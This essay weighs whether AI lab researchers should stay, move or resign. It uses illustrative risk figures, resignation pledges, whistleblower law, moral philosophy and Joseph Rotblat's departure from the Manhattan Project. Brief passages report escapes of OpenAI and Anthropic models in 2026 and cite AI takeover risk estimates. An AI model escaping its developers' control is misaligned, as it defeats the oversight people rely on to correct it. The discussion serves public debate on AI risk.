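|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,649 | −c | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 1,649 | b − c | b − c | 0 |
| 1,650 or more | b − c | b − c | b |

Without a pledge, two kinds of outcome are stable. In one, nobody leaves, even if every employee wants a halt, because nobody gains by going first. In the other, exactly 1,650 employees leave, and none of them would gain by staying because the halt depends on each one.

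Someone who cares about the whole world might leave anyway. If every number of other departures were equally likely, one employee would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of deciding whether the lab halts. If a halt cut the overall risk by one point, leaving would reduce it by 0.0005 points on average. In Gan's three-lab model, the risk falls by 18 points when one lab almost stops, so leaving would reduce it by 0.009 points, as much as the safety researcher does by staying. But a handful of resignations is far more likely than 1,650, so the actual chance of being decisive is much smaller.

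A pledge removes the danger of going first, because everybody keeps their job if too few people sign. It still leaves the temptation to let others make the sacrifice, which appears in the last row. Organisers could reduce that temptation by raising money to support those who leave, or by requiring nearly everyone to sign, but a very high threshold lets a few people block the plan.

Signing also has to be safe, because managers could pass over anyone whose name they saw on the list. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Some signers might then change their minds, so the organisers would need more than 1,650 signatures.

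A halt at Lab A would also leave Lab B racing on. A pledge that took effect only if enough people at both labs signed would address this problem, but it would be much harder to organise. People may also need to act soon. If AI agents did half of Lab A's research and could carry on alone, losing every human researcher would reduce its progress by only about 24%. But if people still did the few tasks that agents couldn't, a small group might be able to stop the lab.

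### The OpenAI revolt and the July letter

The revolt at OpenAI shows what staff can do when they act together. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

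The staff had almost every advantage. Microsoft had promised them jobs, so they risked little by leaving, and each person could see from the number of signatures that they wouldn't be going alone. The board could grant their demand immediately. Many also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

OpenAI's employees used this power to restore a chief executive, defeating a non-profit board that was supposed to put the mission ahead of investors. Some sincerely thought the board had acted badly, and the board never explained itself well. But the employees were threatening to continue the same work at another company. The revolt doesn't show that they would have stopped the work, which would have meant giving up their careers and most of their wealth.

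Nolan reports that the July 2026 letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, instead asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Lichtenberg puts the number of signatories at more than 1,100. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter came after the escape of OpenAI's models. Also in July, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* described escapes at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

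None of the signers threatened to leave, and signing probably took little courage when such senior people were doing it, so the letter is weak evidence of how much any one person would give up. But it is good evidence of how widespread the concern is, which no single resignation can provide. It also makes it harder to dismiss people like Coxon as eccentrics.

The letter's effect on the labs is less clear. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training while they investigated the incidents, partly in response to such concerns. But OpenAI began training a considerably more powerful model on August 28, less than two months after the letter.

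The signatories asked politicians for help and gave their employers no deadline. Even if all of them were among the 20,900 researchers and engineers that Zeki Data tracked, they would make up only about 6% of that group, compared with the 82% needed to stop Lab A in the example.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show that staff win only when they want what makes them richer. Nobody has yet backed a demand for more caution with a credible threat to leave as a group. The July signatories would be a natural group to ask.

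### What the law protects

Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained in June 2024 that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks the group feared weren't illegal.

That was still largely true in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed American law. The federal law that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees. Private-sector workers depend on a patchwork of laws that each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, although New York goes further.

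California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some warnings about danger, but only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage. Someone who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face might have struggled to show that it could do that much harm. The protection also applies only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify.

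Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of this gap by protecting AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger protection, think the amendment has the best chance of reaching a vote.

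Even under a strong law, it would be hard to prove that a firing was retaliation. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk objecting.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to managers or officials, so a post on X may be unprotected even if the same statement to a regulator would be protected. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but it is unclear whether that covers a joint protest about what AI might do to the public.

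New York City's council is considering a different approach, a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fine an AI company pays for a violation they reported. A reward makes a warning less convincing because the whistleblower gives up less to make it, but that matters little if they bring documents that investigators can check. The bill would not have helped Coxon, who accused nobody of breaking a law.

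## Checking motives and moral responsibility

Someone with legal protection for speaking out may still have been wrong to work at the lab. A capabilities researcher at Lab A who thinks the race is dangerous can say that it would go on without them. In the illustrative figures, this is almost true, since their departure delays the lab by 42 minutes. Labs make a similar argument about themselves when they claim, as Fortune described, that no rival would act as responsibly. Philosophers disagree about whether people are excused for taking part in something that would happen without them.

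### George and the chemical weapons job

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job strains the family. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously.

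Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being it produces, so they say George should take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

A researcher at Lab A faces a similar choice. In an earlier example, the successor did 150% as much as the researcher who left, after a three-month gap. By staying, that researcher would delay the lab by about 13 minutes in the first year and 53 minutes in each later year. (All figures for Lab A are illustrative.) That is a small effect for a career. It also depends on the researcher remaining less productive than the successor would be, which a manager may eventually notice.

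Williams objected mainly to the utilitarian's reasoning, not the answer. In a companion case, an officer will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. But if only outcomes count, developing a weapon yourself is no worse than failing to stop somebody else from developing it. Williams thought each person is specially responsible for what they do themselves. Opposing chemical weapons is part of who George is, but utilitarianism requires him to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would lead to a better outcome. Williams understood integrity as the unity between a person's commitments and their actions.

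A utilitarian can reply that refusing would be self-indulgent, because George would be putting his wish to stay uninvolved ahead of the weapons' victims. Most moral theories also expect people to set their own projects aside in an emergency. George's guilt counts for something, but Williams admits that a consistent utilitarian can't give it much weight, because it is only one man's guilt and is mistaken if taking the job is right.

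Williams also doubts that George's refusal would influence anyone else, because he isn't a public figure. A prominent AI researcher's refusal might.

An AI researcher gets less guidance from integrity than George does. George's commitment rules out the work itself, but a commitment to preventing an AI catastrophe could lead someone to join Lab A or to leave it, depending on where they would do more good. Williams's objection applies best to a person who believes nobody should be building superintelligence yet but builds it anyway because a colleague would otherwise do it faster. Carlsmith holds roughly that belief, but he joined Anthropic to shape how its model behaves.

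Even a strict consequentialist should be wary of the claim that one person makes no difference. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover, who accepted that an act with no effect isn't wrong but thought that people often overlook effects. For example, someone may conclude that their donation won't help anybody because it won't end a famine. In Gan's model, one ordinary capabilities researcher changes the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.001 percentage points. If everyone alive is at stake, even a tenth of that would be an expected 8,000 lives.

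People also treat effects too small to notice as zero. Glover imagines 100 bandits robbing 100 villagers, who each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but each bandit has stolen 100 beans, the equivalent of a whole lunch.

### Sharing responsibility for what a lab does

Some harms can't be divided into individual shares. Kagan (2011) describes a harder case for consequentialists, in which the results are bad if enough people act but no individual's act seems to make any difference. Leaving Lab A can look like this. In the example, its managers halt work on the breakthrough only after about 1,650 people leave, so the hundredth departure doesn't stop the work.

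Derek Parfit changed his mind about such cases. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither man could have prevented the death by holding his fire, yet both seem to have acted wrongly. In 1984 Parfit explained the wrong by pointing to what the two men did together, and called it a mistake to consider only the effects of each act by itself. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, notes that Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about cases like this one.

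Parfit later came to think the mistake had been his own. In *What We Together Do* (1988), he argues that people should choose whichever act has the best expected effects, given what they have reason to believe. If neither gunman knows about the other, each has every reason to think that his shot will kill, and that is enough to make it wrong. On this view, a lab employee's decision depends on the earlier estimates, including the small chance that their departure would halt the lab.

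On Parfit's view, a decision can be right even if it turns out badly. But he judges decisions by what people *ought* to believe given the evidence, so a researcher who avoids reading about their lab's accidents can't use ignorance as an excuse.

Christopher Kutz thinks people are accountable for what they do together "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). Thousands of airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and hardly any of them individually affected how much of the city burned. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) holds each of them accountable for the firestorm because they intentionally took part.

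One of Kutz's examples resembles the situation of an AI lab employee. Miriam has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She protests that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't disown the project while contributing to it.

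A researcher who says they only make Lab A's training runs more efficient is in the same position. The purpose of those runs is to produce a more powerful model. On Kutz's view, the researcher shares responsibility for whatever wrong the lab does with that model, even if the lab could have replaced them the next day.

Safety researchers are harder to judge. They want to make the model less dangerous, but the company may employ them partly to get it released. Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, because some people can deceive themselves about their jobs indefinitely. She asks instead whether a person's description of their role fits the organisation's actual rules and aims. By that test, safety researchers can claim to restrain Lab A only if their job gives them some power to slow it down.

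Kutz's principle applies only if the lab is doing something wrong, and its staff disagree about whether it is. Exposing billions of people to a risk of death without their consent seems wrong even if no disaster follows. But a lab has a serious defence if it reduces the total risk by keeping a more reckless lab from winning. Being accountable also doesn't mean that a researcher must leave, because someone who helped build a dangerous model might have a duty to stay and make it safer.

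### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

People who worry about AI often compare it with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, likens today's AI engineers to the project's scientists, who saw the dangers but felt powerless to set limits. An AI scientist writing in Scientific American points out that only one of the project's scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left after the German bomb effort had stopped.

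Rotblat was a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939 and began to fear that Germany would build a bomb. Lizka recounts in *Remembering Joseph Rotblat* that he went back to Warsaw that summer and asked his mentor, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Wertenstein wouldn't advise him, but said he would not work on a bomb himself. Germany invaded Poland two days after Rotblat returned to Liverpool. His wife was trapped in Poland, and the Nazis later murdered her.

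Rotblat started work on the bomb in November. *Leaving the Manhattan Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his 1985 essay, in which he explained his reasoning. He had thought the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and had never imagined that they would use it themselves. He later realized that this reasoning was flawed because Hitler might not have been deterred.

In March 1944, soon after Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the director of the Manhattan Project told him over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

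*Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, gives the reasons Rotblat heard for staying. The most common was curiosity. Many scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. These three groups were the scientists with a social conscience, and Rotblat thought most of the others were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

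The argument about Japan was serious. Waiting for the test is harder to defend, because by then the bomb would exist. An AI researcher who puts off thinking about leaving until the next model has finished training makes the same mistake.

Rotblat wrote the essay forty years after the events, and it isn't entirely reliable. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), his biographer Brown calls the circumstances far more complicated than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. According to a 2005 obituary in The New York Review of Books, he said in emails that he left because of the intelligence about Germany, not the remark about the Soviet Union.

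Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb from being built. Security officers had compiled a false dossier accusing him of spying, and they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going, so he couldn't persuade anyone to follow. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

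The comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI labs fails in several ways. Rotblat joined the project because Germany might be building a bomb, and intelligence officers could find out whether it was. Lab A's staff already know that their rivals are racing. Someone who joined Lab A to keep a more reckless lab from winning could follow Rotblat's reasoning and stay as long as that lab remains a threat.

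By late 1944 the Manhattan Project also had no serious competitor, whereas Lab B would continue if Lab A stopped. AI researchers are usually free to explain why they resign, and their work may bring large benefits as well as dangers. The American government had to decide to drop the bomb, but an AI that escaped human control could cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to cause it. That makes it even riskier to put off the debate until the system exists.

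### Pressures to stay

Unlike the Los Alamos scientists, employees of AI labs can own shares in the organization building the technology. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). In August, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) described the unprecedented wealth that a planned stock-market listing was expected to bring Anthropic's more than 2,500 employees.

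One applicant told Mills that Anthropic had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. That's a good question for researchers to ask themselves, but it's less useful in an interview, where candidates can guess the right answer.

Unvested shares penalise leaving, as they did for Coxon. Vested shares don't, but they still give their owner a financial motive to believe that the company is doing good. Companies can reduce the pressure to stay by letting shares vest sooner. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* reports that OpenAI has scrapped a six-month wait for new employees. Selling shares reduces both the pressure to stay and the motive to think well of the company. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* cites an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic have sold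 $14 billion worth privately over five years. Pledging shares to charity helps less than it might seem, because the donor still wants the charity to get the money.

Money can affect even an honest researcher's judgement. Some of the estimates for Lab A are based on guesses that nobody can check. The safety researcher's influence was worth 0.005 percentage points, assuming a 1% chance of persuading the lab to adopt a precaution. Someone who wants to stay could easily convince themselves that the chance is 3%, which raises the figure to 0.015. Someone who wants to leave could settle on 0.1%, and the benefit almost disappears. Bengio warns about this kind of motivated reasoning.

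Status and loyalty matter too. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign to stop Google from signing a military contract without binding limits on autonomous weapons. Several of Google's senior AI researchers had pledged in 2018 not to support such weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures and drafted 25 pages of proposed safeguards, but Google signed in April 2026. Turner resigned, and those researchers stayed.

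Turner thinks that equity, friendships at work and a self-image tied to the company make it hard for insiders to stand firm, and that fear of the US government also played a part. This is only Turner's account, and outsiders can't tell what the others did in private. The pledge also didn't mention resigning or specify whether selling general-purpose AI to an army counts as supporting autonomous weapons.

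Fatalism can also keep people in their jobs. A researcher who believes the outcome is already fixed can carry on with interesting, well-paid work and feel no responsibility for it. But if the outcome is fixed, their safety work can't change it either. Researchers should be suspicious if they consider themselves replaceable when estimating the harm they do and irreplaceable when estimating the good, because that combination is a very convenient reason to stay. Both can be true, as an earlier section explained.

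Views can change too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose a researcher joins Lab A believing that the chance of catastrophe is 20%, while their colleagues' average estimate is 5%. If the researcher's estimate moves 2% of the remaining distance towards that average every month, it never changes by more than 0.3 percentage points in a month, but it falls to about 14% after two years. The colleagues may be right, and they probably know the models better. But the researcher may not be able to tell whether they changed their mind because of evidence or because they spent two years around the same people.

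Lizka identifies features of Los Alamos that made ethical doubts easier to ignore, including secrecy, isolation from outsiders, admiration for the leaders, urgency and a clear enemy. She thinks Rotblat resisted partly because he had thought about the bomb before joining and was less absorbed in the project's social life. He also talked regularly with the physicist Niels Bohr, who feared an arms race.

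### Pressures to leave

People also have selfish reasons to resign. A researcher whose friends disapprove of AI labs can win their approval by leaving, and no longer has to defend the job. Turner's essay begins by recalling how the rationalist community, an online movement with a strong interest in AI risk, honours defiance. Rotblat's fame may also make resigning more attractive, since being the only person to leave makes a better story than staying.

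Leaving can also relieve guilt immediately, whether or not it makes anyone safer. When a safety researcher left Lab A and the post stayed empty for nine months, the overall risk of catastrophe rose by 0.022 percentage points. If that researcher left mainly to feel better, the utilitarian could fairly call the decision self-indulgent.

Exhaustion, a quarrel with a manager, a better offer or having enough money can each feel like a principled reason to leave. If someone decides their lab is reckless a month after selling $5 million of shares, perhaps they had kept quiet because of the money, or perhaps they want a rest. Neither explanation shows whether the lab is reckless.

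### Practical checks

Lizka recommends writing down the reasons for taking a job and the circumstances that should end it, ideally before starting. Her template separates red lines, which mean leaving, from red flags, which mean seriously considering it. The conditions work best if each is tied to a reason for staying and the researcher can see whether it has happened. Some possible conditions for Lab A are:

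| Reason for staying | Too vague | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| The lab is more careful than its rivals | It stops caring about safety | It releases a model that failed a test its own policy requires |
| Safety staff can change decisions | Managers stop listening | Two releases in a row go ahead despite the team's written objections |
| The research helps every lab | The lab becomes too secretive | It blocks a safety paper for more than six months |
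| The lab would use a lead to be cautious | It gets carried away | It pulls ahead and still shortens its safety tests |

Most of these conditions should probably be red flags. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance the lab has become reckless, and that each condition has an 80% chance of being met if it has and a 10% chance if it hasn't. If one condition is met, the chance that the lab is reckless rises to only 47%. If two independent conditions are met, it rises to 88%. A researcher could therefore treat one as a reason for an immediate review and two as a reason to resign.

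Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has argued that setting such lines years in advance is unrealistic because people will probably draw them in the wrong places. Turner, who quotes him, thinks people who decide under pressure are even less reliable. Both have a point, so a researcher could allow themselves to revise the conditions only at a scheduled review, and never just after a condition has been met.

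Outside advisers can help, as Wertenstein and Bohr helped Rotblat. The best advisers don't depend on the lab for income or friendships, and at least one should be sceptical about AI risk. It helps if the researcher asks what they think before telling them which choice he or she is leaning towards. But confidentiality limits what the researcher can tell them, and a friend from the same movement may share the researcher's blind spots even if that friend works elsewhere.

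George's finances gave him little freedom to refuse. A researcher who spends $150,000 a year and has $300,000 in savings, not counting company shares, could live for two years without a salary. Keeping that freedom means spending much less than the lab pays and treating unvested shares as worthless. Savings don't give the same freedom to someone whose visa depends on their employer, and they don't reduce the influence of status or loyalty.

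Regular reviews make gradual changes easier to see. Every six months, the researcher could estimate the lab's chance of winning, the risk if it wins compared with the risk if a rival does, and their own chance of changing a decision. They should write these estimates down before looking at the previous ones, then identify the evidence behind any large change. They could also ask whether they would accept the job today if they had already left.

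The same biased person still does the review, so an adviser should see the results. The researcher should also set a date and keep to it, because there will always be another model about to finish training and so a reason to postpone. If the breakthrough is two years away, reviews every six months allow only about four chances to reconsider. A sudden acceleration in the lab's research would be a good reason to hold the next review early.

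## A worked comparison of staying, moving and leaving

This calculation combines the earlier estimates for the three people at Lab A. Each figure is the change in the overall chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, from one year of work, compared with quitting quietly for a job unrelated to AI. A minus sign means that a choice makes catastrophe less likely than quitting would. All the figures are illustrative. Labs A and B are level, and a win by Lab B is five percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe than a win by Lab A.

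An ordinary capabilities researcher who stays makes Lab A 0.004 points more likely to win, which lowers the risk by 0.0002 points. The researcher also brings the breakthrough forward by 0.03 of a day. If a year's delay would cut the risk by one point, this adds 0.00008 points to the risk. Lab A's speed changes the date only if Lab A finishes first, so half that increase would be more accurate, but the full figure leaves some margin for the dangers of haste. Staying therefore lowers the risk by about 0.00012 points. At Lab B, the same researcher would raise the risk by 0.00028 points, because both effects would increase it.

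A safety researcher who stays lowers the risk by 0.01 points, but faster racing cancels about 30% of that, leaving 0.007. If they did the same work at an independent testing body, weaker access would make it only 30% as effective at each lab. But the work would help whichever lab won, so the move would keep 60% of the 0.007-point benefit, or about 0.004 points.

The research leader's 1.1 days covered only the effect on 300 colleagues. Rounding up to 1.5 days to include the leader's own work makes the leader's figures fifty times the ordinary researcher's.

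| Person and choice | Through who wins | Through haste | Through safety work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher stays | −0.0002 | +0.00008 | – | −0.00012 |
| Ordinary researcher moves to Lab B | +0.0002 | +0.00008 | – | +0.00028 |
| Safety researcher stays | – | – | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Safety researcher joins an independent body | – | – | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Research leader stays | −0.01 | +0.004 | – | −0.006 |
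| Research leader moves to Lab B | +0.01 | +0.004 | – | +0.014 |

The safety researcher achieves about sixty times as much by staying as the ordinary researcher does. The research leader seems to achieve nearly as much as the safety researcher, but that estimate is less reliable because it is the difference between two larger effects.

### What a resignation has to achieve

Suppose capability restraint would cut the overall risk by five points. A public resignation would then have to raise the chance of restraint by 0.14 percentage points (0.007/5), or about 1 in 700, to match the safety researcher's 0.007 points.

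By the earlier guesses, the average public resignation raises the chance of a good AI law by 0.1 percentage points. If the chance of restraint rises by the same amount, resigning is worth 0.005 points, slightly less than staying.

The ordinary capabilities researcher gives up much less by resigning publicly, so their break-even effect is only 0.0024 percentage points, or about 1 in 40,000. By these figures, they should resign publicly even if they expect to have only a fortieth of the average effect.

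These results depend on timing, since Lambert points out that most warnings before Coxon's faded without spreading beyond the AI safety community. If a serious incident raised the chance of wide attention from one in twenty to one in five, a resignation would be worth nearly three times the break-even. In a quiet month, with a chance of one in a hundred, it would be worth about a seventh of the break-even.

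Restraint might also be worth more than five points. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 25%, close to the average for Labs A and B, a common rule on research cuts it by 21 points, to about 4%. A cut that large would lower the safety researcher's break-even to 0.03 percentage points. But Gan assumes that the rule binds every lab and that they all obey it, and a law that a resignation helped to pass would probably be much weaker.

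A safety researcher who resigns and joins an independent body keeps 0.004 of the 0.007 points. To make up the other 0.003, the resignation only has to raise the chance of restraint by about 0.06 percentage points, and the average resignation would raise it by more than that.

Benton also favors such a move because he hopes to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible, which could change the companies' incentives. If he is right, good work at METR makes restraint more likely even without press coverage of the resignation.

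The figure of 0.004 points is based on the assumption that the independent body would otherwise have hired someone who would have done 60% of the researcher's work, the same share that a successor restores at Lab A. If the runner-up was just as good as the researcher, the move has no effect beyond its publicity. If the body would otherwise have left the post empty all year, the move is worth about 0.01 points, which is more than staying, even if the researcher tells no one why they left.

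### When the research leader should move

Staying at Lab A reduces risk by 0.006 points, while moving to Lab B increases it by 0.014, so moving adds 0.02 points compared with staying. If the leader already worked at Lab B, moving to Lab A would reduce risk by 0.02 points.

The size of the leader's contribution doesn't affect which choice is best, because it multiplies the benefit of helping the safer lab and the harm from haste equally. When the labs are level, a year of extra progress at the safer lab would lower the risk by about half the difference in conditional risk between the labs, but raise it by one point through haste. Capabilities work there therefore reduces risk overall only if the difference is more than two points. If it is smaller, the leader and the ordinary researcher should both leave both labs.

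But a research leader can also influence how careful a lab is. Since Lab B wins half the time, the leader can offset the 0.02 points of risk added by the move by making a win by Lab B 0.04 points safer. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk from a lab's win by one point at whichever lab adopted it. A 4% chance of persuading Lab B to adopt it, with no chance of persuading Lab A, would be enough to offset the move. A leader who expects to have much more influence at the careless lab could therefore have a good reason to join it. They would have to keep Lab A's secrets, because sharing a training method that put Lab B three weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be would add 0.14 points, seven times the risk added by the move itself.

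The leader could also leave Lab A for a public project. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public developer can sometimes make people better off. UChicago Harris explains that a government-sponsored project designed for safety rather than speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private labs to be more careful. The move would give up the leader's 0.006 points, but it would make up for that if it made a win by either lab just 0.006 points safer. The leader would need to check that the project would put safety first, since a government that feared losing to another country might use it to join the race.

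### Estimates that reverse a recommendation

The table changes one estimate at a time and keeps the rest.

| Estimate | Value used | Recommendation changes | New recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra conditional risk at Lab B | 5 points | Below 2 points | Capabilities researcher and research leader leave |
| Benefit of a year's delay | 1 point | Above 2.5 points | Capabilities researcher and research leader leave |
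| Winner's advantage (W) | 0.7 | Below about 0.3 | Capabilities researcher and research leader leave |
| Lab A's position | Level | More than about a year ahead | Capabilities researcher and research leader leave |
| Lab A's position | Level | More than about 5 months behind | Safety researcher joins an independent body |
| Work lost if the safety researcher leaves | 40% | Below about 29% | Safety researcher resigns publicly |

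The difference in caution between the labs could be much larger than five points. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at from 7% to 75%, depending on how much backing and effort safety gets. If a win by Lab B were 30 points more dangerous than a win by Lab A, the leader would lower the risk by nearly 0.06 points by staying at Lab A, about ten times the figure in the first table. But much of Greenblatt's range comes from differences in political and institutional support, which would affect rival labs alike. If all the companies are as unprepared as Bengio believes, the difference may be close to zero.

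The assumption that a year's delay cuts the risk by one point is the weakest of these, and it favours staying. In Gan's model, slowing every lab enough to delay the breakthrough by a month cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 1.3 points if racing carries a 25% risk, and by about 2.1 points if it carries a 75% risk. That is roughly 15 and 25 points a year, although the rates would change over a delay that long. At these rates, a win by Lab B would have to be at least 15 points more dangerous than a win by Lab A before ordinary capabilities work at Lab A did any good, even if the harm from haste is halved because Lab A may not finish first. Someone who doubts Gan's figures could divide them by five and still conclude that the researcher should leave.

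W matters because a lab that finishes second may still build and release its own system. The threshold of 0.3 assumes that the benefit of helping the safer lab win shrinks in proportion to W. A lower W also makes labs race less hard. In Gan's main case, each loser keeps a quarter of what the winner gets, so W is 0.75. Lowering W to 0.5 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and raising it to 0.9 increases the chance to 81%.

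So restraint prevents less harm when W is low, but it may also be easier to achieve. Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how much easier for two evenly matched states with fairly little uncertainty about the technology. If W = 1, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause as long as a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If W = 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.8. A lead makes a joint pause harder to sustain, because the state that is behind has more to gain from breaking it. If W is still 0.7 but the leader has a 73% chance of winning, the threshold for the other state doubles to about 1.65. These results are about states, but two labs with the same incentives would face the same problem.

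Whether the safety researcher should stay also depends on Lab A's position. If Lab A is a year behind, its chance of winning is 12% and staying is worth only 0.0017 points, while an independent body could still help whichever lab won. If Lab A is a year ahead, staying is worth 0.012 points, and a resignation would have to raise the chance of restraint by 0.25 percentage points to match it.

Replaceability matters mainly for the safety researcher. If Lab A leaves the post empty for nine months and then recovers half the work, staying is worth 0.015 points and the break-even for resigning rises to 0.31 percentage points. For a capabilities researcher, replaceability changes the size of the effect but not its direction, unless the successor would do more than the researcher did.

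The value of the team's work is just as uncertain. The post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research but considers the labs' efforts too little, too late. If Lab A's safety team cut conditional risk by half a point rather than five, staying would be worth 0.0007 points, a seventh as much as the average public resignation.

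### Mistakes in combining the estimates

A researcher can easily claim a whole team's effect as their own. Suppose two safety researchers build a test that lowers the overall risk by 0.02 points, and neither could have built it alone. Each has a counterfactual contribution of 0.02 points, so adding the two gives 0.04, twice the actual reduction.

The blog post *Shapley values* (2019) recommends a different measure for joint work, which averages what each participant adds on joining, across every possible order of joining. Here, whoever joins first adds nothing without the other and whoever joins second adds 0.02 points, so each averages 0.01 points and the shares now add up to the total.

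The choice of measure can change a decision. Suppose each of the two could instead do work worth 0.015 points elsewhere. If either left alone, the lab would lose 0.02 points, so both stay. But if both left, they would achieve 0.03 points between them, which is more than the 0.02 they contribute together by staying. Comparing 0.015 with the Shapley value of 0.01 correctly leads them to consider leaving together. If one of them will stay whatever happens, the other should use the counterfactual figure, because the loss from leaving is then 0.02 points.

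Causes that work together raise the same problem. Gan divides the extra danger from racing between the contest for a commercial prize and labs' disregard for the danger they create for others. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the disregard closes 39%. If each cause were measured by removing it first, the two shares would add up to 152% of the gap. Gan also averages the contest's share over the two orders, which gives its Shapley value, 65%.

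Rivals' reactions can matter more than the effects in the first table. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an ordinary researcher changed the risk by 0.012 points, a hundred times the 0.00012 points in that table. The models differ on the direction of this effect, so 0.00012 can't be taken as the researcher's total effect.

A difference in caution may also disappear during the race. Fernández Domingos and Han found in their experiment that winners' and losers' rates of unsafe choices tended to rise and fall together, more so when the maximum risk of a setback was higher. One likely reason is that players copied each other. If a researcher stays at Lab A because it is five points safer, it may no longer be safer after a year of close competition with Lab B.

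People also count the same effect twice. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and rose further when chief executives called for a slowdown. An estimate of the resignation's effect based on all of that attention already includes what the chief executives added, so giving the resignation extra credit for prompting them would count that part twice. A safety researcher who moves to METR could make a similar mistake by including better outside testing in both the value of their new work and the chance of restraint.

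The same applies to a researcher's evidence about their own ability. If three labs make the researcher large offers, they may all be relying on the same well-known paper. In that case, the second and third offers add little evidence beyond the first.

Finally, small differences between guesses mean very little. On the figures above, a safety researcher lowers the risk by about 0.009 points by resigning publicly and joining an independent body, and by 0.007 points by staying, so leaving looks about 30% better. But suppose each estimate has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, which is optimistic for most of them, and the errors are independent. Then the chance that leaving is really better is only about 57%. Even an option that looked ten times as good as the other would still have a 7% chance of being worse.

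A researcher whose best options are this close should treat them as tied. They can look for better evidence on whichever estimate would reverse the answer, such as who would get the job at the independent body. If the options are still tied, they can reasonably decide on grounds the calculation leaves out, including whether they are willing to share responsibility for what the lab does.
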